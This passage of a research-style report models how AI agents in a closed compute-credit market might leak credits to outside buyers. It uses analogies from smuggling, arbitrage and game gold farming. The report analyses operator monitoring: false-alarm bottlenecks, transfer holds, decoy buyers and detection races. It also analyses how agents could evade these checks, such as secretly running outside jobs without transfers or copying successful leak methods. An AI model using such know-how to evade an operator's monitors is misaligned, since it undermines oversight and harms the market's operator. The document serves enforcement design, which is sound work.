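When inspectors are very scarce, the outcome depends on the initial crime rate and not on the size of the penalty. In the simulations, an inspection costs a quarter of the reward for finding a crime, so inspecting is worthwhile if more than 25% of citizens are criminals. If crime starts below that level, inspectors soon stop inspecting and everyone eventually turns to crime. If it starts above that level, inspectors keep working until crime disappears.

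Kleiman and Kilmer's model implies the opposite, because enforcers have plenty of time for each offender when crime is low. The difference is whether enforcers keep looking when they find very little. In an agent market, that would depend on the operator's budget and incentives, and a programme the operator has shut down may be hard to restart. Dilme and Garrett (2017) model these starting costs, such as hiring specialists and researching targets. They use the model to explain why a publicised success can reduce offending for a while.

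### Automated monitoring and false alarms

An operator could replace much of its auditing with software that examines every transfer. This would make inspection cheaper, which reduces leakage in the inspection game. If an audit cost $2 instead of $200, the equilibrium leakage rate would fall from 10% to 0.1%.

Some evidence from traffic enforcement suggests that automation makes people think they are more likely to be caught. *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes* cites a survey in which 61% of people in cities with red-light cameras thought someone who ran a red light was likely to get a ticket, compared with 46% in cities without them. The difference is fairly modest, and running a red light is easier to recognise than a leak hidden among ordinary transactions.

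If a monitor makes mistakes, staff capacity can still limit detection. Suppose 1,000 agents make 100,000 transfers a period, of which 100 are leaks. The monitor flags 90% of leaks and 2% of honest transfers, or 90 leaks and 1,998 honest transfers. If staff can investigate only 50 flagged transfers, chosen at random, they will catch about two leaks. The chance of catching any particular leak is about 2.2%, far below the 13% needed to deter leaking by confiscation alone. The chance would be almost as low if only one agent were leaking, so zero leakage is no longer a stable outcome.

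More honest traffic also lowers the probability of detection, even though the monitor examines every transfer separately. If the number of honest transfers doubles, so does the number of false alarms, and the detection probability falls to about 1.1%. At the original volume, the operator could raise the detection probability to 13% only by cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.25%.

At $200 an investigation, the operator would spend about $4,600 for each confirmed leak, more than twice what catching it is worth to them, and might reasonably stop investigating. The monitor still helps, because investigating flagged transfers starts to cover its cost once about 0.25% of all transfers are leaks, compared with 10% for random audits.

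The operator could remove the bottleneck by punishing every flagged trader automatically. Detection would rise to 90%, but each honest transfer would have a 2% chance of being punished. With confiscation and an $18,500 fine, an honest trader would lose an average of $570 on a $10,000 batch. Many would presumably leave, especially those with thin margins. But automatic punishment would allow smaller fines, since confiscation alone would be a strong deterrent at that detection rate.

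False alarms weaken deterrence more when the monitor catches few leaks. Suppose it catches 5% of leaks and wrongly penalises 2% of honest transfers. Leaking then adds only three percentage points to a trader's risk of punishment. To deter leaks at a price gap of $1.50, the fine on 1,000 credits would have to rise from $18,500 to $37,500, and honest traders would sometimes have to pay it too.

Holding flagged transfers until someone checked them would be gentler, but most of the honest ones would never be released, because there are more than 2,000 new flags each period and only 50 investigations.

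## How fixed channel costs delay leakage

A trader has to pay for a leakage channel before moving any credits, even when detection is weak. In the running example the channel costs $900, which is enough to stop small traders from leaking at price gaps where large traders would profit. This fixed cost is a weaker deterrent if traders can share or reuse a channel, and it could become weaker still if they can copy one another's methods.

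### The minimum profitable volume

At a price gap of $1.50, each credit earns the trader an average of 42.5 cents after handling and the risk of confiscation. The fixed costs average $1,000, so the trader has to move about 2,350 credits to break even. In general,

**minimum volume = (dS + F)/[(1 − d)g − dv − c].**

The minimum volume rises quickly as the gap narrows, from about 540 credits at a gap of $3 to 7,140 at $1.20 and more than 22,000 at $1.10. Below the $1.05 floor set by handling and confiscation, no volume is large enough to cover the fixed cost.

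The fixed channel cost accounts for nine-tenths of the smallest batch a trader can leak profitably. Without that cost, a trader facing a $1.50 gap would need only about 235 credits. A trader whose batches start at 500 credits and grow by 10% a month would have to wait 17 months to cover it and leak at a profit.

### Sharing a channel

If ten traders each move 1,000 credits through one channel and split its $900 cost, while each still risks its own credits and deposit, the break-even gap falls from $2.11 to about $1.25. At a gap of $1.50, leaking is profitable with only three traders, since each contributes $300 and breaks even at about $1.47. Sharing can't lower the break-even gap below $1.16, which covers handling and the expected penalty.

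A specialist could open the channel and charge traders to use it. The drug trade has such specialists. *Cash and carry* (2019) studies Colombian smugglers who moved cash from the Netherlands to Colombia, using financial records that Dutch police found. Caulkins and Reuter's *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (2010) describes smuggling as a service that many competing suppliers sell. A kilogram of cocaine that costs less than $1,500 to export from Colombia sells for around $15,000 in Miami, although a courier would carry a legal kilogram for under $50. The paper attributes almost all of the difference to compensation for risk.

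A specialist pays the fixed cost and recovers it by charging customers a fee per credit. If its customers move 10,000 credits in total and competition keeps the fee close to cost, the fee is 9 cents per credit. At a gap of $1.50, this lowers the minimum profitable volume for one trader from about 2,350 credits to about 300.

But when traders share a channel, one discovery can expose everyone. The table shows the break-even gap for different numbers of traders, each with its own 5% chance of being detected. In the last two columns, catching one trader may also lead the operator to each of the others, who then lose their credits and deposits too.

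| Traders sharing | No exposure | 10% chance of exposure | Certain exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.11 | $2.11 | $2.11 |
| 2 | $1.63 | $1.70 | $2.35 |
| 4 | $1.39 | $1.60 | $3.62 |
| 10 | $1.25 | $1.86 | $9.03 |

If exposure is certain, even two traders do better with separate channels. With a 10% chance of exposure, the best group has four members, because each newcomer saves the others less money than the last one did but adds about the same risk. At that risk, no group could profit from a $1.50 gap. Without any risk of exposure, three traders could barely profit from it, but they would expect to make only $25 each, and a 2% chance of exposure would eliminate that profit.

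The risk can also change as a channel gets busier. *The Interdictor's Lot* (Cave and Reuter, 1988), a study for the US Defense Department, points out that extra traffic on a drug route can overstretch the authorities at first but later attracts more enforcement, which raises the risk for everyone on the route.

### How long a channel lasts

The $2.11 break-even gap assumes that a trader uses a channel once. A channel that stays open spreads its cost over many batches. Suppose the operator closes it with probability x after each batch, whether or not it caught that batch. The channel always carries a first batch, carries a second with probability 1 − x, a third with probability (1 − x)², and so on. Its expected lifetime is

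**1 + (1 − x) + (1 − x)² + … = 1/x batches.**

The average channel cost per batch is therefore F divided by 1/x, or xF. Replacing F with xF in the earlier formula gives the break-even gap for batches of 1,000 credits.

| Chance of closure after each batch | Expected lifetime | Channel cost per batch | Break-even gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 batches | $45 | $1.21 |
| 10% | 10 batches | $90 | $1.25 |
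| 25% | 4 batches | $225 | $1.39 |
| 50% | 2 batches | $450 | $1.63 |
| 100% | 1 batch | $900 | $2.11 |

At a gap of $1.50, a batch earns an average of $325 towards the cost of the channel. The trader therefore needs the channel to last about 2.8 batches, so the operator can make leaking unprofitable by closing channels at least 36% of the time.

To choose between closing channels and catching batches, the operator should compare what each costs the trader. When a channel is closed, the trader has to spend $900 on another one. When a batch is caught, the trader ends up $13,500 worse off than if it had got through, losing $10,000 of credits, the $2,000 deposit and the $1,500 price gap. If channels last 20 batches on average, raising the detection probability from 5% to about 7.1% would deter leaking as much as raising the closure rate from 5% to 36%.

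Closing a channel costs the trader more than losing a batch only if

**F > q(v + g) + S.**

In the example, the channel would have to cost more than $13,500 for closure to hurt the trader more than a caught batch. If it cost $20,000, the trader would need about 62 batches to recover the money at a gap of $1.50, so even a 2% chance of closure after each batch would make the channel a bad investment. Closure can also hurt more when batches are small and the trader has no deposit to lose. A trader who leaks 50 credits at a time loses $575 when the operator catches a batch, less than the $900 it costs to replace the channel. An operator may also find it easier to shut an outside account than to trace the traders behind it, so closing channels could be the better policy even when each closure hurts a trader less than a caught batch.

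The drug trade shows how the threat of closure can discourage investment. Caulkins and Reuter note that dealers dilute and package drugs by hand, though simple machines could do the work for a small fraction of the cost. Enforcement makes it too risky to keep such machines in one place.

Closing channels delays leakage much less when they are cheap to replace. Campana describes human smuggling as a fragmented market of independent local operators whose networks are often temporary. The market is easy to enter, which makes it resilient and expensive to police. If opening a new channel cost a trader only $50, closing the channel after every batch would raise the break-even gap for compute credits to no more than about $1.21.

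### Learning by doing

During the 1980s, American authorities seized more cocaine and arrested more smugglers, yet cocaine became much cheaper and more of it entered the country. Simple smuggling models predict the opposite, because tougher enforcement should raise smugglers' costs and therefore prices. Cave and Reuter suggest that smugglers were learning. With each delivery, a smuggler learns more about the authorities' methods and builds relationships with suppliers and customers, so later deliveries cost less.

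They measure experience as a weighted sum of past deliveries:

**E = Σ δ^(t − s) x_s.**

Here x_s is the amount a smuggler delivered in an earlier period s, t is the current period, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how long the lessons stay useful. If δ is 0.5, a delivery of 100 units counts as 50 units of experience in the next period and 25 in the one after.

Enforcement raises drug prices in this model, but prices still tend to fall as smugglers gain experience. In one of Cave and Reuter's simulations, which uses arbitrary units, the price falls from 0.63 to 0.32 over ten periods. If enforcement permanently raises every smuggler's costs, the price starts at 1.11 and falls to 0.68. Someone who saw only the second set of prices might think enforcement was failing, even though the final price is more than twice what it would otherwise have been. An agent market's operator could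 make the same mistake if it judged enforcement by whether the outside price of leaked credits was falling.

Experienced smugglers can make large profits when the market also needs novices to meet demand, because the price then has to cover the novices' higher costs. Those profits attract newcomers, who may accept losses at first in return for experience. Enforcement that mostly catches novices protects experienced smugglers from future competitors, so their profits stay high and keep attracting replacements for the novices who are caught. *Smuggling and border enforcement*, which combines a formal model with a history of opium smuggling in Southeast Asia, similarly finds that enforcement can deter low-skilled smugglers while high-skilled ones open other routes.

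The compute-credit example shows why a novice might accept a loss. Suppose every batch needs a new channel and the price gap is $1.50 per credit. A novice expects to lose $575 on a first batch of 1,000 credits, but learns enough from it to cut the channel cost from $900 to $400 and handling from 50 to 20 cents per credit. Each later batch earns an average of $225, so three of them more than repay the initial loss. If the operator changed its safeguards often enough to make the experience useless after two more batches, the novice would have no reason to start. Cave and Reuter likewise recommend varying enforcement unpredictably so that what smugglers learn goes out of date.

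The evidence for this model is limited. Cave and Reuter based the assumption that experience lowers costs on intuition, published accounts and some interviews with smugglers. They also assumed that becoming a novice costs nothing, so their model has no equivalent of the $900 channel. Because their simulation covers only smugglers who ignore the future, it can't show whether novices enter at a loss. Depending on the shape of demand, the best enforcement policy in the simulation is either to target experienced smugglers or to keep novices out.

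Later price data fit the model but don't confirm it. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that an American cocaine seller's risk of imprisonment was more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985, while the price fell by three-quarters. But the fall could have a cause other than learning. *Can Supply Restrictions Lower Price?*, by Caulkins, Reuter and Taylor, argues that because violent dealers raise other dealers' costs, removing them can make drugs cheaper. *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* summarises a review that found little evidence that tougher enforcement raises prices, though the few available studies all have serious problems.

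### Experience that agents can copy

A human smuggler's experience is hard to pass on. Cave and Reuter expect some of it to spread when people change employers or watch one another, but they doubt that smugglers could sell it for its full value. AI agents, by contrast, could simply copy a method that worked.

If copying an experienced trader's method were free, every newcomer could start with that trader's costs. The break-even gap in the learning example would fall from $2.11 to about $1.26 for everyone, and nobody would have to trade at a loss first. Removing the most experienced smuggler, as Cave and Reuter recommend, would achieve less because other agents would still have the method.

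Free copying can strengthen or weaken an owner's incentive to learn. An owner with ten agents could lose $575 on one agent's first batch and then earn $225 from each of the other nine, or $2,025 in total. But an owner whose rivals could copy the method might wait for someone else to pay for the first attempt. Learning should therefore be fastest where one owner runs many agents, or where a specialist can charge for access to a channel without revealing how it works.

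Researchers have studied this kind of copying for ordinary tasks. An "agent skill" is a package of instructions, and sometimes code and reference material, that an agent loads when a task requires it. *SoK* (2026), a review, reports that people can already get skills through online marketplaces and examines an attack carried out through one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) adds that language models make skills easier to create, adapt and maintain.

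Several experiments found that skills transfer well. *SKILL-DISCO* (2026) built a library of skills with GPT-4o and gave it unchanged to six models, including GPT-4o. Every model completed its tasks in fewer steps on average, and no success rate fell. The small open model Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on 98.5% of tasks in a simulated household, slightly more than GPT-4o's 96.3%. *Trace2Skill* (2026) reports gains of up to 57.65 percentage points on questions about tables when skills moved from a smaller model to a larger one. *EvoSkill* (2026) applied a skill for persistent searching, unchanged, to a different benchmark and raised the score by 5.3 points.

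But copying doesn't always work. In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models skills that worked well for stronger ones. In six of eight comparisons, the weaker model did worse with the skill than without it. For example, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on spreadsheet tasks fell from 48% to 39.5%. The stronger models had been filling in steps that the instructions left out.

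Lan and colleagues fixed this by comparing how the two models worked and adding the missing steps to the skill. All eight weaker set-ups then did better than they had without a skill. The rewriting used 20 training tasks and 30 validation tasks for each benchmark, and it needed successful attempts by a stronger model. Adapting a skill therefore takes work, even though copying the file takes almost none. *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All* (2026) tries to reduce that work with a trained system that rewrites a new skill for a particular model in one step.

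In the learning example, a newcomer who had to spend $100 adapting the method for its first batch would break even at about $1.37 instead of $1.26, still far below $2.11. This suggests that channel costs won't delay leakage for long. But the operator of an agent market would try to make the skill stop working, and nobody did that in these experiments, which used tasks such as editing spreadsheets and searching the web.

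## How agents' search speed changes the threshold

A newcomer can gain a leakage channel by copying a method, but still has to find an outside buyer for the credits. The calculation has so far assumed that a buyer is already waiting. Software agents should find buyers much faster than people do, and Tomašev and colleagues expect competition to push agents towards "high-frequency negotiation", as it pushed share trading towards faster computers.

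Faster search makes leaking more worthwhile by shortening the wait for a buyer. Once the wait is short, more speed saves little time, so it matters only if it also changes the chance of detection or the price the trader gets.

### The cost of waiting for a buyer

Let L be the search speed, measured as the average number of buyers an agent finds per hour. Buyers turn up at random and each would take a whole batch, so the average wait for the first one is 1/L hours. Suppose holding a credit costs $0.10 an hour because credits lose value as their expiry date approaches. Waiting then costs an average of $0.10/L per credit, and the formula becomes

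**break-even g = [dv + c + 0.10/L + (dS + F)/q] / (1 − d).**

The other numbers are those of the running example, with a 5% chance of detection.

| Buyers found per hour | Average wait | Waiting cost per credit | Break-even gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 hours | $2.00 | $4.21 |
| 0.5 | 2 hours | $0.20 | $2.32 |
| 5 | 12 minutes | $0.02 | $2.13 |
| 50 | 72 seconds | $0.002 | $2.11 |

Increasing search speed from 0.05 to 5 buyers an hour halves the break-even gap, but going from 5 to 50 narrows it by only about two cents. The gap never falls below the original $2.11, however fast search becomes. For a trader who already finds five buyers an hour, instant search would save $20 on a batch of 1,000 credits, so extra speed is worth no more than that.

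### Detection during the wait

The result changes if a short wait also gives the operator less time to notice. Suppose the operator can detect a leak only while the credits are waiting for a buyer, perhaps by scanning for unusual holdings, and can't trace them after the sale. It detects waiting batches at a rate of m per hour. The buyer and the operator are then in a race, and the chance that the operator wins is

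**d = m/(m + L).**

If m, the operator's detection rate per hour, is 0.01, the operator would take an average of 100 hours to find a batch that never sold. An agent that finds 0.05 buyers an hour gets caught about 17% of the time, and one that finds five an hour gets caught about 0.2% of the time. The wait now ends when the operator finds the batch or the agent finds a buyer, so its average length is 1/(m + L) hours, where L is the rate at which the agent finds buyers.

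| Buyers found per hour, L | Monitoring rate, m | Detection probability | Break-even gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 16.7% | $6.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 2.0% | $1.87 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.2% | $1.45 |
| 5 | 1 | 16.7% | $4.10 |

Speeding up search a hundredfold now lowers the break-even gap by $4.63, more than twice as much as when detection stayed at 5%. Handling and the channel cost, which come to $1.40 per credit, make up almost all of the remaining gap.

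In the last row, monitoring is also a hundred times faster. The chance of detection returns to 16.7%, because it depends only on the ratio of m to L, and the trader's advantage over the operator disappears. The break-even gap is still $1.98 lower than in the first row, entirely because waiting costs less.

The operator can be slower than the agents. If agents find five buyers an hour, the operator can catch 5% of batches by detecting a waiting batch after an average of 3.8 hours. If they find 500 an hour, catching the same share requires an average of a little over two minutes. Only software could react that quickly, and its alerts might still have to queue for a limited number of human investigators.

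An operator that can't speed up its monitoring could slow down the sale. Suppose it holds every transfer of credits for five hours while it keeps monitoring. With m at 0.01 and L at 5, the hold raises the chance of detection from 0.2% to about 5% and the break-even gap from $1.45 to $2.65. Honest traders would have to wait too, at a cost of 50 cents per credit. The hold fails if the trader keeps the credits in its own account and secretly runs the buyer's computing jobs, since no transfer takes place.

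The effect of search speed depends on when detection happens. An operator with a complete record of transactions can catch a trader weeks after the sale, and finding a buyer faster does not reduce that risk.

### How fast arbitrage changes the gap

Arbitrage is buying a good where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive, and leakage is a forbidden kind of arbitrage. Arbitrage tends to narrow the gap between the two prices, so faster agents may start leaking at a smaller gap but earn less on each credit.

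Suppose the gap is $3 before anyone leaks, each leaked batch narrows it by 10 cents, and detection is back at 5%. Slow agents need a gap of $4.21, so none of them leak. Agents that find five buyers an hour need only $2.13, so eight of them leak and the gap falls to $2.20. Each expects to make $70 on its batch, for a total of $560, while one fast agent acting alone would have expected $735. Faster search therefore raises leakage from zero to 8,000 credits but leaves each agent very little profit.

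High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell securities in fractions of a second, offers a test of this reasoning in a market where arbitrage is legal. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Cramton, Budish and Shim, 2015) used exchange data timed to the millisecond. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) summarises its findings for two securities that follow the S&P 500 share index, a futures contract and a fund. Their prices move almost perfectly together over a minute or longer but not over a millisecond, so a trader who sees one price move can profit by trading the other security before its price catches up. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011.

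These opportunities stayed just as profitable, which doesn't fit the simple prediction that faster arbitrage earns less. This is probably because each opportunity begins with a sudden price change, whose size doesn't depend on how fast traders are. Speed determined who got the profit and how soon the price gap closed. Traders then spent much of the profit trying to be first. Romero mentions a $300 million cable that cut the transmission time between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13, and reports that some firms paid up to $300,000 a month to use it.

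The competition over speed has continued since then. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, find about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. Races most often last 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

A closed agent market could have both short-lived and lasting price gaps. If the outside price of processing time suddenly jumped, the first agents to react could leak credits before the price settled, and they might spend heavily to be first. A gap created by a subsidy lasts longer, so a slow trader loses nothing by arriving later unless other traders have already leaked enough to narrow it.

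Cramton and colleagues propose to end the race between trading firms by having exchanges collect orders and process them together, for example every tenth of a second, so that arriving a millisecond earlier would gain a trader nothing. An operator could also settle transfers of credits in batches, but to give its monitors time. Settling every ten hours would impose the same average delay as the five-hour hold.

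### Bitcoin prices in Korea

Large price gaps can persist when finding a buyer is easy but moving money is hard, as happened with bitcoin. *Trading and Arbitrage in Cryptocurrency Markets* (Makarov and Schoar, 2019) compared prices on 34 exchanges in 19 countries. From December 2017 to early February 2018, bitcoin cost on average over 15% more in Korea than in the United States, and for several days the difference reached 40%. Prices on exchanges within the same country typically differed by no more than 1%.

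Slow search can't explain the Korean gap, since the Korean exchanges had heavy trading and small differences between buying and selling prices. Trading costs, which Makarov and Schoar put at 0.5% to 0.75% for a large trader's round trip, can't explain it either. They estimate that traders could have made at least $2 billion more from such gaps over those months.

The difficulty was getting the proceeds out of Korea. A trader who bought bitcoin in the United States and sold it in Korea ended up with Korean won, and residents and companies moving more than $50,000 a year abroad had to justify the transfers to the authorities. Some traders also feared that these transfers would prompt money-laundering inquiries, according to BloombergQuint's *Bitcoin's 43% Arbitrage Trade Is a Lot Tougher Than It Looks*. They faced the risk of detection after the sale, when a faster search could no longer help.

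The best evidence that capital controls mattered is that price gaps were much smaller for trades between cryptocurrencies, which involved no ordinary money. The dollar price of bitcoin differed by more than 20% between the two countries, while the price of ethereum, another cryptocurrency, differed by only about 3% when measured in bitcoin. But controls may not fully explain the bitcoin gap. Makarov and Schoar note that large institutions could reportedly get around them, which makes its size surprising, and suggest that fears about the safety of exchanges may have kept some traders away.

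Delays can sustain smaller price gaps even without such controls. An updated version of *Building Trust Takes Time* (2018) attributes gaps between exchanges partly to the time it takes to settle a bitcoin transfer. It reports an average price difference of about 0.33% across 120 pairs of exchanges between January 2018 and October 2019.

The same bottleneck would limit how much a fast agent could leak. Suppose a trader can afford only one batch at a time, and the proceeds take 72 hours to get back into the market. If finding a buyer takes 20 hours, the trader can leak about 7.8 batches in 30 days. If the search is 100 times faster and takes 12 minutes, the trader can leak about 10 batches, only 27% more.

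An operator could create such a delay by holding money that enters through the gateway, but this would work less well than Korea's controls. The bitcoin traders' profits were stuck in Korea, whereas a trader that leaks compute credits gets paid in the human economy, where its owner probably wants the money. The hold would delay only the money sent back in to buy the next batch, and an owner with enough savings could keep several batches moving at once.

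### Fast agents that choose badly

Faster search can also get the trader a better price. Suppose outside buyers' offers are spread evenly between $2 below and $2 above the average. An agent that takes the first offer can expect the average, while one that collects four offers and takes the best can expect $1.20 more. At five buyers an hour, collecting four offers costs 8 cents per credit in waiting, so the agent that collects four can break even when the average offer is about $10.99, compared with $12.13 for the agent that takes the first. At 0.05 buyers an hour, collecting four offers would take 80 hours and cost $8 per credit, far more than the $1.20 gain.

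Experiments suggest that many agents would choose too quickly. In *Magentic Marketplace*, customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid for an order. They chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and almost never chose the third. Replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

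In *Magentic Marketplace*, raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced the benefit to customers by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses regardless of how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted many more, but its results also got worse, according to Microsoft's summary of the paper. Several models came close to the best possible outcome when the researchers gave them the three best matches, so finding good matches was a large part of the difficulty.

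These were 2025 models in a simulated market where no participant learned from experience, but newer agents have similar weaknesses. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested shopping agents on nine simulated websites. The agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time on neutral versions of the sites, but only 17.3% when the sites used common sales tactics such as sponsored listings and costs revealed late. In the hardest test, GPT-5.6 Sol chose among 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. It succeeded 90% of the time on the neutral site. On the version with sales tactics, it failed all 50 attempts, stopping on the first page each time.

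Other studies also find that order matters. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that shopping agents strongly favour options they see early. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), the first of several identical tools had a share of agents' choices about 72 percentage points higher, although Claude preferred the second. *PriceBench* (2026) draws conclusions about a model's preferences only if the model passes a test for this kind of bias.

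Better instructions can greatly improve how agents search. Li and colleagues built a system that makes an agent settle what the user wants before browsing and check its decision before buying. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in the hardest test from zero to 80%. Traders could copy the system as easily as any other skill, so an operator shouldn't assume that leaking agents will keep searching badly.

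Until agents improve, their tendency to accept the first offer might help the operator, which could pose as an outside buyer and respond to agents selling leaked credits faster than real buyers do. Suppose these decoys reply first in 20% of searches and agents accept the first offer 60% of the time, the lowest rate in *Magentic Marketplace*. The decoys would then raise the detection probability from 5% to about 16%, and the break-even gap for an agent that finds five buyers an hour from $2.13 to $4.05. The agents in those experiments were buying, not selling, and had no reason to suspect a trap, so a real leaker might be more careful. But a decoy could also catch careful agents by making the highest offer.

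## What online game currencies show

People have sold online game currencies for real money since the late 1990s, although most games forbid it. Game companies have therefore long dealt with something close to leakage from a closed agent market. They create the currency and control how players transfer it, but buyers pay on outside websites, where the companies can't see the payment. Companies have tried limiting transfers between players, offering an official way to buy currency, and banning accounts, each of which changes a different part of the break-even formula.

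### Gold farming

Gold farming means earning a game's currency to sell it. A buyer pays through a website, and the seller then meets the buyer in the game and hands over the currency without taking anything in the game in return. Some sellers hire people to play, and many use bots, programs that repeat simple money-making tasks around the clock.

The price gap exists because earning game currency takes time, and some people's time is much cheaper than others'. One estimate from the mid-2000s put the number of gold farmers at more than 150,000, most of them in China, earning an average of about $145 a month. Suppose a farmer who earns $1 an hour collects a million coins in that hour, and a player with a well-paid job will pay $5 for them rather than collect them himself. A million coins then has a unit value of $1 and a price gap of $4, so the gap ratio is 4. The company would have to catch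 80% of the coins to deter the sale by confiscation alone.

A change in local wages can change this gap even if the game stays the same. During Venezuela's economic crisis, many people could earn more playing games such as RuneScape than in a salaried job, even though playing earned them only a few dollars a day. So when illicit sales change after a new rule, the cause may be a change in wages rather than the rule.

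### RuneScape's limits on trade

RuneScape is an online role-playing game run by the British company Jagex. In December 2007, Jagex said in *A Word About Our Updates* that bots, gold sellers and scammers had become common enough to threaten the game. Sellers could deliver gold only by giving it away, so Jagex decided to stop trades in which one side received much more than the other.

Under the rule in Jagex's *Trade and Drop Changes*, a player could gain or lose no more than 3,000 coins' worth of value through trade every 15 minutes. Jagex applied the limit immediately to certain accounts, most of them new, because sellers used new accounts to replace banned ones. It extended the limit to everyone else in January 2008. Jagex also blocked less obvious transfers, such as a seller dropping gold for the buyer to pick up. Engadget's *RuneScape's wilderness PvP and free trade have returned* (2011)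 adds that Jagex capped the stakes in duels and stopped players from killing one another for their items in an area called the Wilderness.

At 3,000 coins every 15 minutes, delivering a million coins would take about 83 hours. Using several sellers wouldn't help, because the limit also applied to the buyer's gains. In the formula, such a rule raises the handling cost c and reduces the batch size q. If a limit forced the compute-credit trader to move 100 credits at a time instead of 1,000, and each batch needed its own channel, the break-even gap would rise from $2.11 to about $11.58 without the operator having to catch anyone.

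In December, before the limit applied to most players, Jagex reported a "dramatic reduction" in the number of sellers. It gave no figures, and it had been closing other routes for months. The events after Jagex removed the limit are more informative.

The rule hurt ordinary players, who could no longer give a friend a valuable item or fight over each other's equipment. Jagex admitted that the change would be hard on rule-abiding players and wouldn't bring in money or members. It offered substitutes, such as a way to share the rewards of fighting together, and loosened the limit for players who had completed more quests. According to Mod Mark, in *Trade margin increase*, the most experienced paying members could eventually transfer up to 60,000 coins every 15 minutes. At that rate a million coins would take about four hours, but a seller would first have to earn hundreds of quest points on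 the account, which raises the channel cost F.

*RuneScape Referendum*, Gerhard's announcement for Jagex, reports that more than 1.2 million players voted in a referendum that ended in January 2011, and 91% wanted free trade back. Jagex restored it on 1 February. According to the player-written RuneScape Wiki, Jagex had justified the vote by saying it was now better at fighting bots.

Later that year, Jagex's *Update on our ongoing battle against bots* called botting an "inevitable" result of the decision. Jagex said the problem was "still huge" and that it was struggling to keep up with companies that worked on bots full time. It then brought back part of the limit. In *Anti-Gold-Farming Measures*, its chief executive, Gerhard, announced that new free accounts could give away only 25,000 coins a day until they paid for membership. Since accounts could receive any amount, a seller could still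 deliver a million coins in a day with 40 free accounts. The new rule therefore made large orders harder to deliver but did not cap their size.

Leakage apparently moved as the formula predicts, falling when transfers became difficult and rising when they became easy again. But the evidence is mostly Jagex's statements to players, and it includes no count of illicit sales before or after the change. Bots may also have improved during those three years. In-game prices are also inconclusive. The RuneScape Wiki reports that many fell sharply around the reopening, partly because players expected bots to return, but some raw materials soon cost more than before.

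### Official tokens

CCP Games tried to take away the sellers' customers in its space game EVE Online by introducing PLEX, a token worth 30 days of playing time, in November 2008. *The Way of the PLEX*, written for CCP by GM Grimmi (2009), explains that one player buys a PLEX for real money and sells it inside the game for ISK, EVE's currency. Another player buys it with ISK and uses it to pay for a subscription.

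PLEX gives players an official way to buy ISK from other players. Unlike a gateway that lets traders export credits, it does not let them turn ISK back into cash. It changes the price gap g, because few buyers will pay an illicit seller more than the official price.

The available data don't allow a clean comparison of illicit prices before and after PLEX. Engadget reported that illicit sellers had to cut their prices to compete, but gave no figures. *CCP's War on Illicit RMT* (Nosy Gamer, 2014), by a blogger who tracked the black market, cites a price history in which the price of ISK fell about 14% a year from 2007 to 2011. That period begins before PLEX was introduced, so the token can't explain the whole decline.

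By April 2014 the two prices were very close. A billion ISK cost $24.33 through PLEX, while the median asking price among 18 illicit sellers was $23.92, less than 2% lower. But buyers often paid much less than the advertised prices. *CCP's War on Illicit RMT* (Nosy Gamer, 2015) found from auction site data that illicit buyers saved about $10 to $12 in March 2015 and $7 to $10 in August, apparently per billion ISK.

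Illicit buyers of ISK, the currency in EVE Online, need a lower price than the official one because CCP, the game's developer, can take back the ISK and ban their accounts. This risk limits what sellers can charge, as it does for leaked credits that an operator might cancel.

The official price only loosely caps the illicit price, though. Over the summer of 2014, the official price fell 4.2%, while the lowest illicit price fell 25.7% and the median illicit price rose 3.1% (Nosy Gamer, 2014). The official and illicit prices then moved in opposite directions for several months in 2016. In *CCP's War on Illicit RMT*, Nosy Gamer (2016) thinks players suddenly wanted ISK to buy skills from one another, which raised the official price, while new sellers on the auction site kept the illicit price down.

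CCP doesn't fully control the ceiling either, since players decide how much ISK a PLEX is worth. After CCP opened a global PLEX market in July 2025, the price fell from 6 million to 5 million ISK by November (Nosy Gamer, 2025, *A Quick Look At EVE Online's Global PLEX Market*). (CCP had by then divided PLEX into much smaller units.) If the dollar price of PLEX stayed the same, buying ISK officially became 20% more expensive, which gave illicit sellers room to charge more.

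RuneScape later introduced a similar token called the Bond. A week after the launch, Jagex's Mod Pips reported in *Bonds* that the wealth gold farmers brought into the game had dropped by 81%, the number of illicit trades by 61% and the amount traded by 63%. The formula predicts a fall, but in roughly the same week Jagex also upgraded its tool for analysing trades and banned tens of thousands of accounts that used unauthorised software, so the Bond's own effect is unknown. One week is also too short to show whether sellers adapted, and Jagex had a commercial reason to present the Bond favourably.

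Blizzard, which runs World of Warcraft, introduced a token in 2015, but cash sales of gold have continued. TechRadar's *Blizzard issues stark warning to WoW* describes illicit trading as a long-running problem in the modern and classic versions of the game. In October 2026, GamesRadar+'s *Blizzard warns WoW Forever players* reported that Blizzard had acted against people buying gold in a test version of its next release. Blizzard will delete everyone's progress when the test ends, so these players paid real money for currency that would soon disappear. This suggests that planning to reset an experimental agent market may not prevent leakage.

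Steam, an online shop for PC games, shows how an official currency can make the price gap hard to measure. Players can sell game items to one another there, but they are paid in Steam wallet credit, which they can't withdraw as cash. Outside sites trade many of the same items for cash, usually at lower prices. Suppose a rare item sells for $100 of credit on Steam or $75 in cash outside. A player who wants little else from Steam might value the $100 of credit at only $60, and would gain $15 by taking the cash. An operator that compared only the listed prices would miss this incentive to leak, because the item's listed price is higher inside.

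### Mass bans

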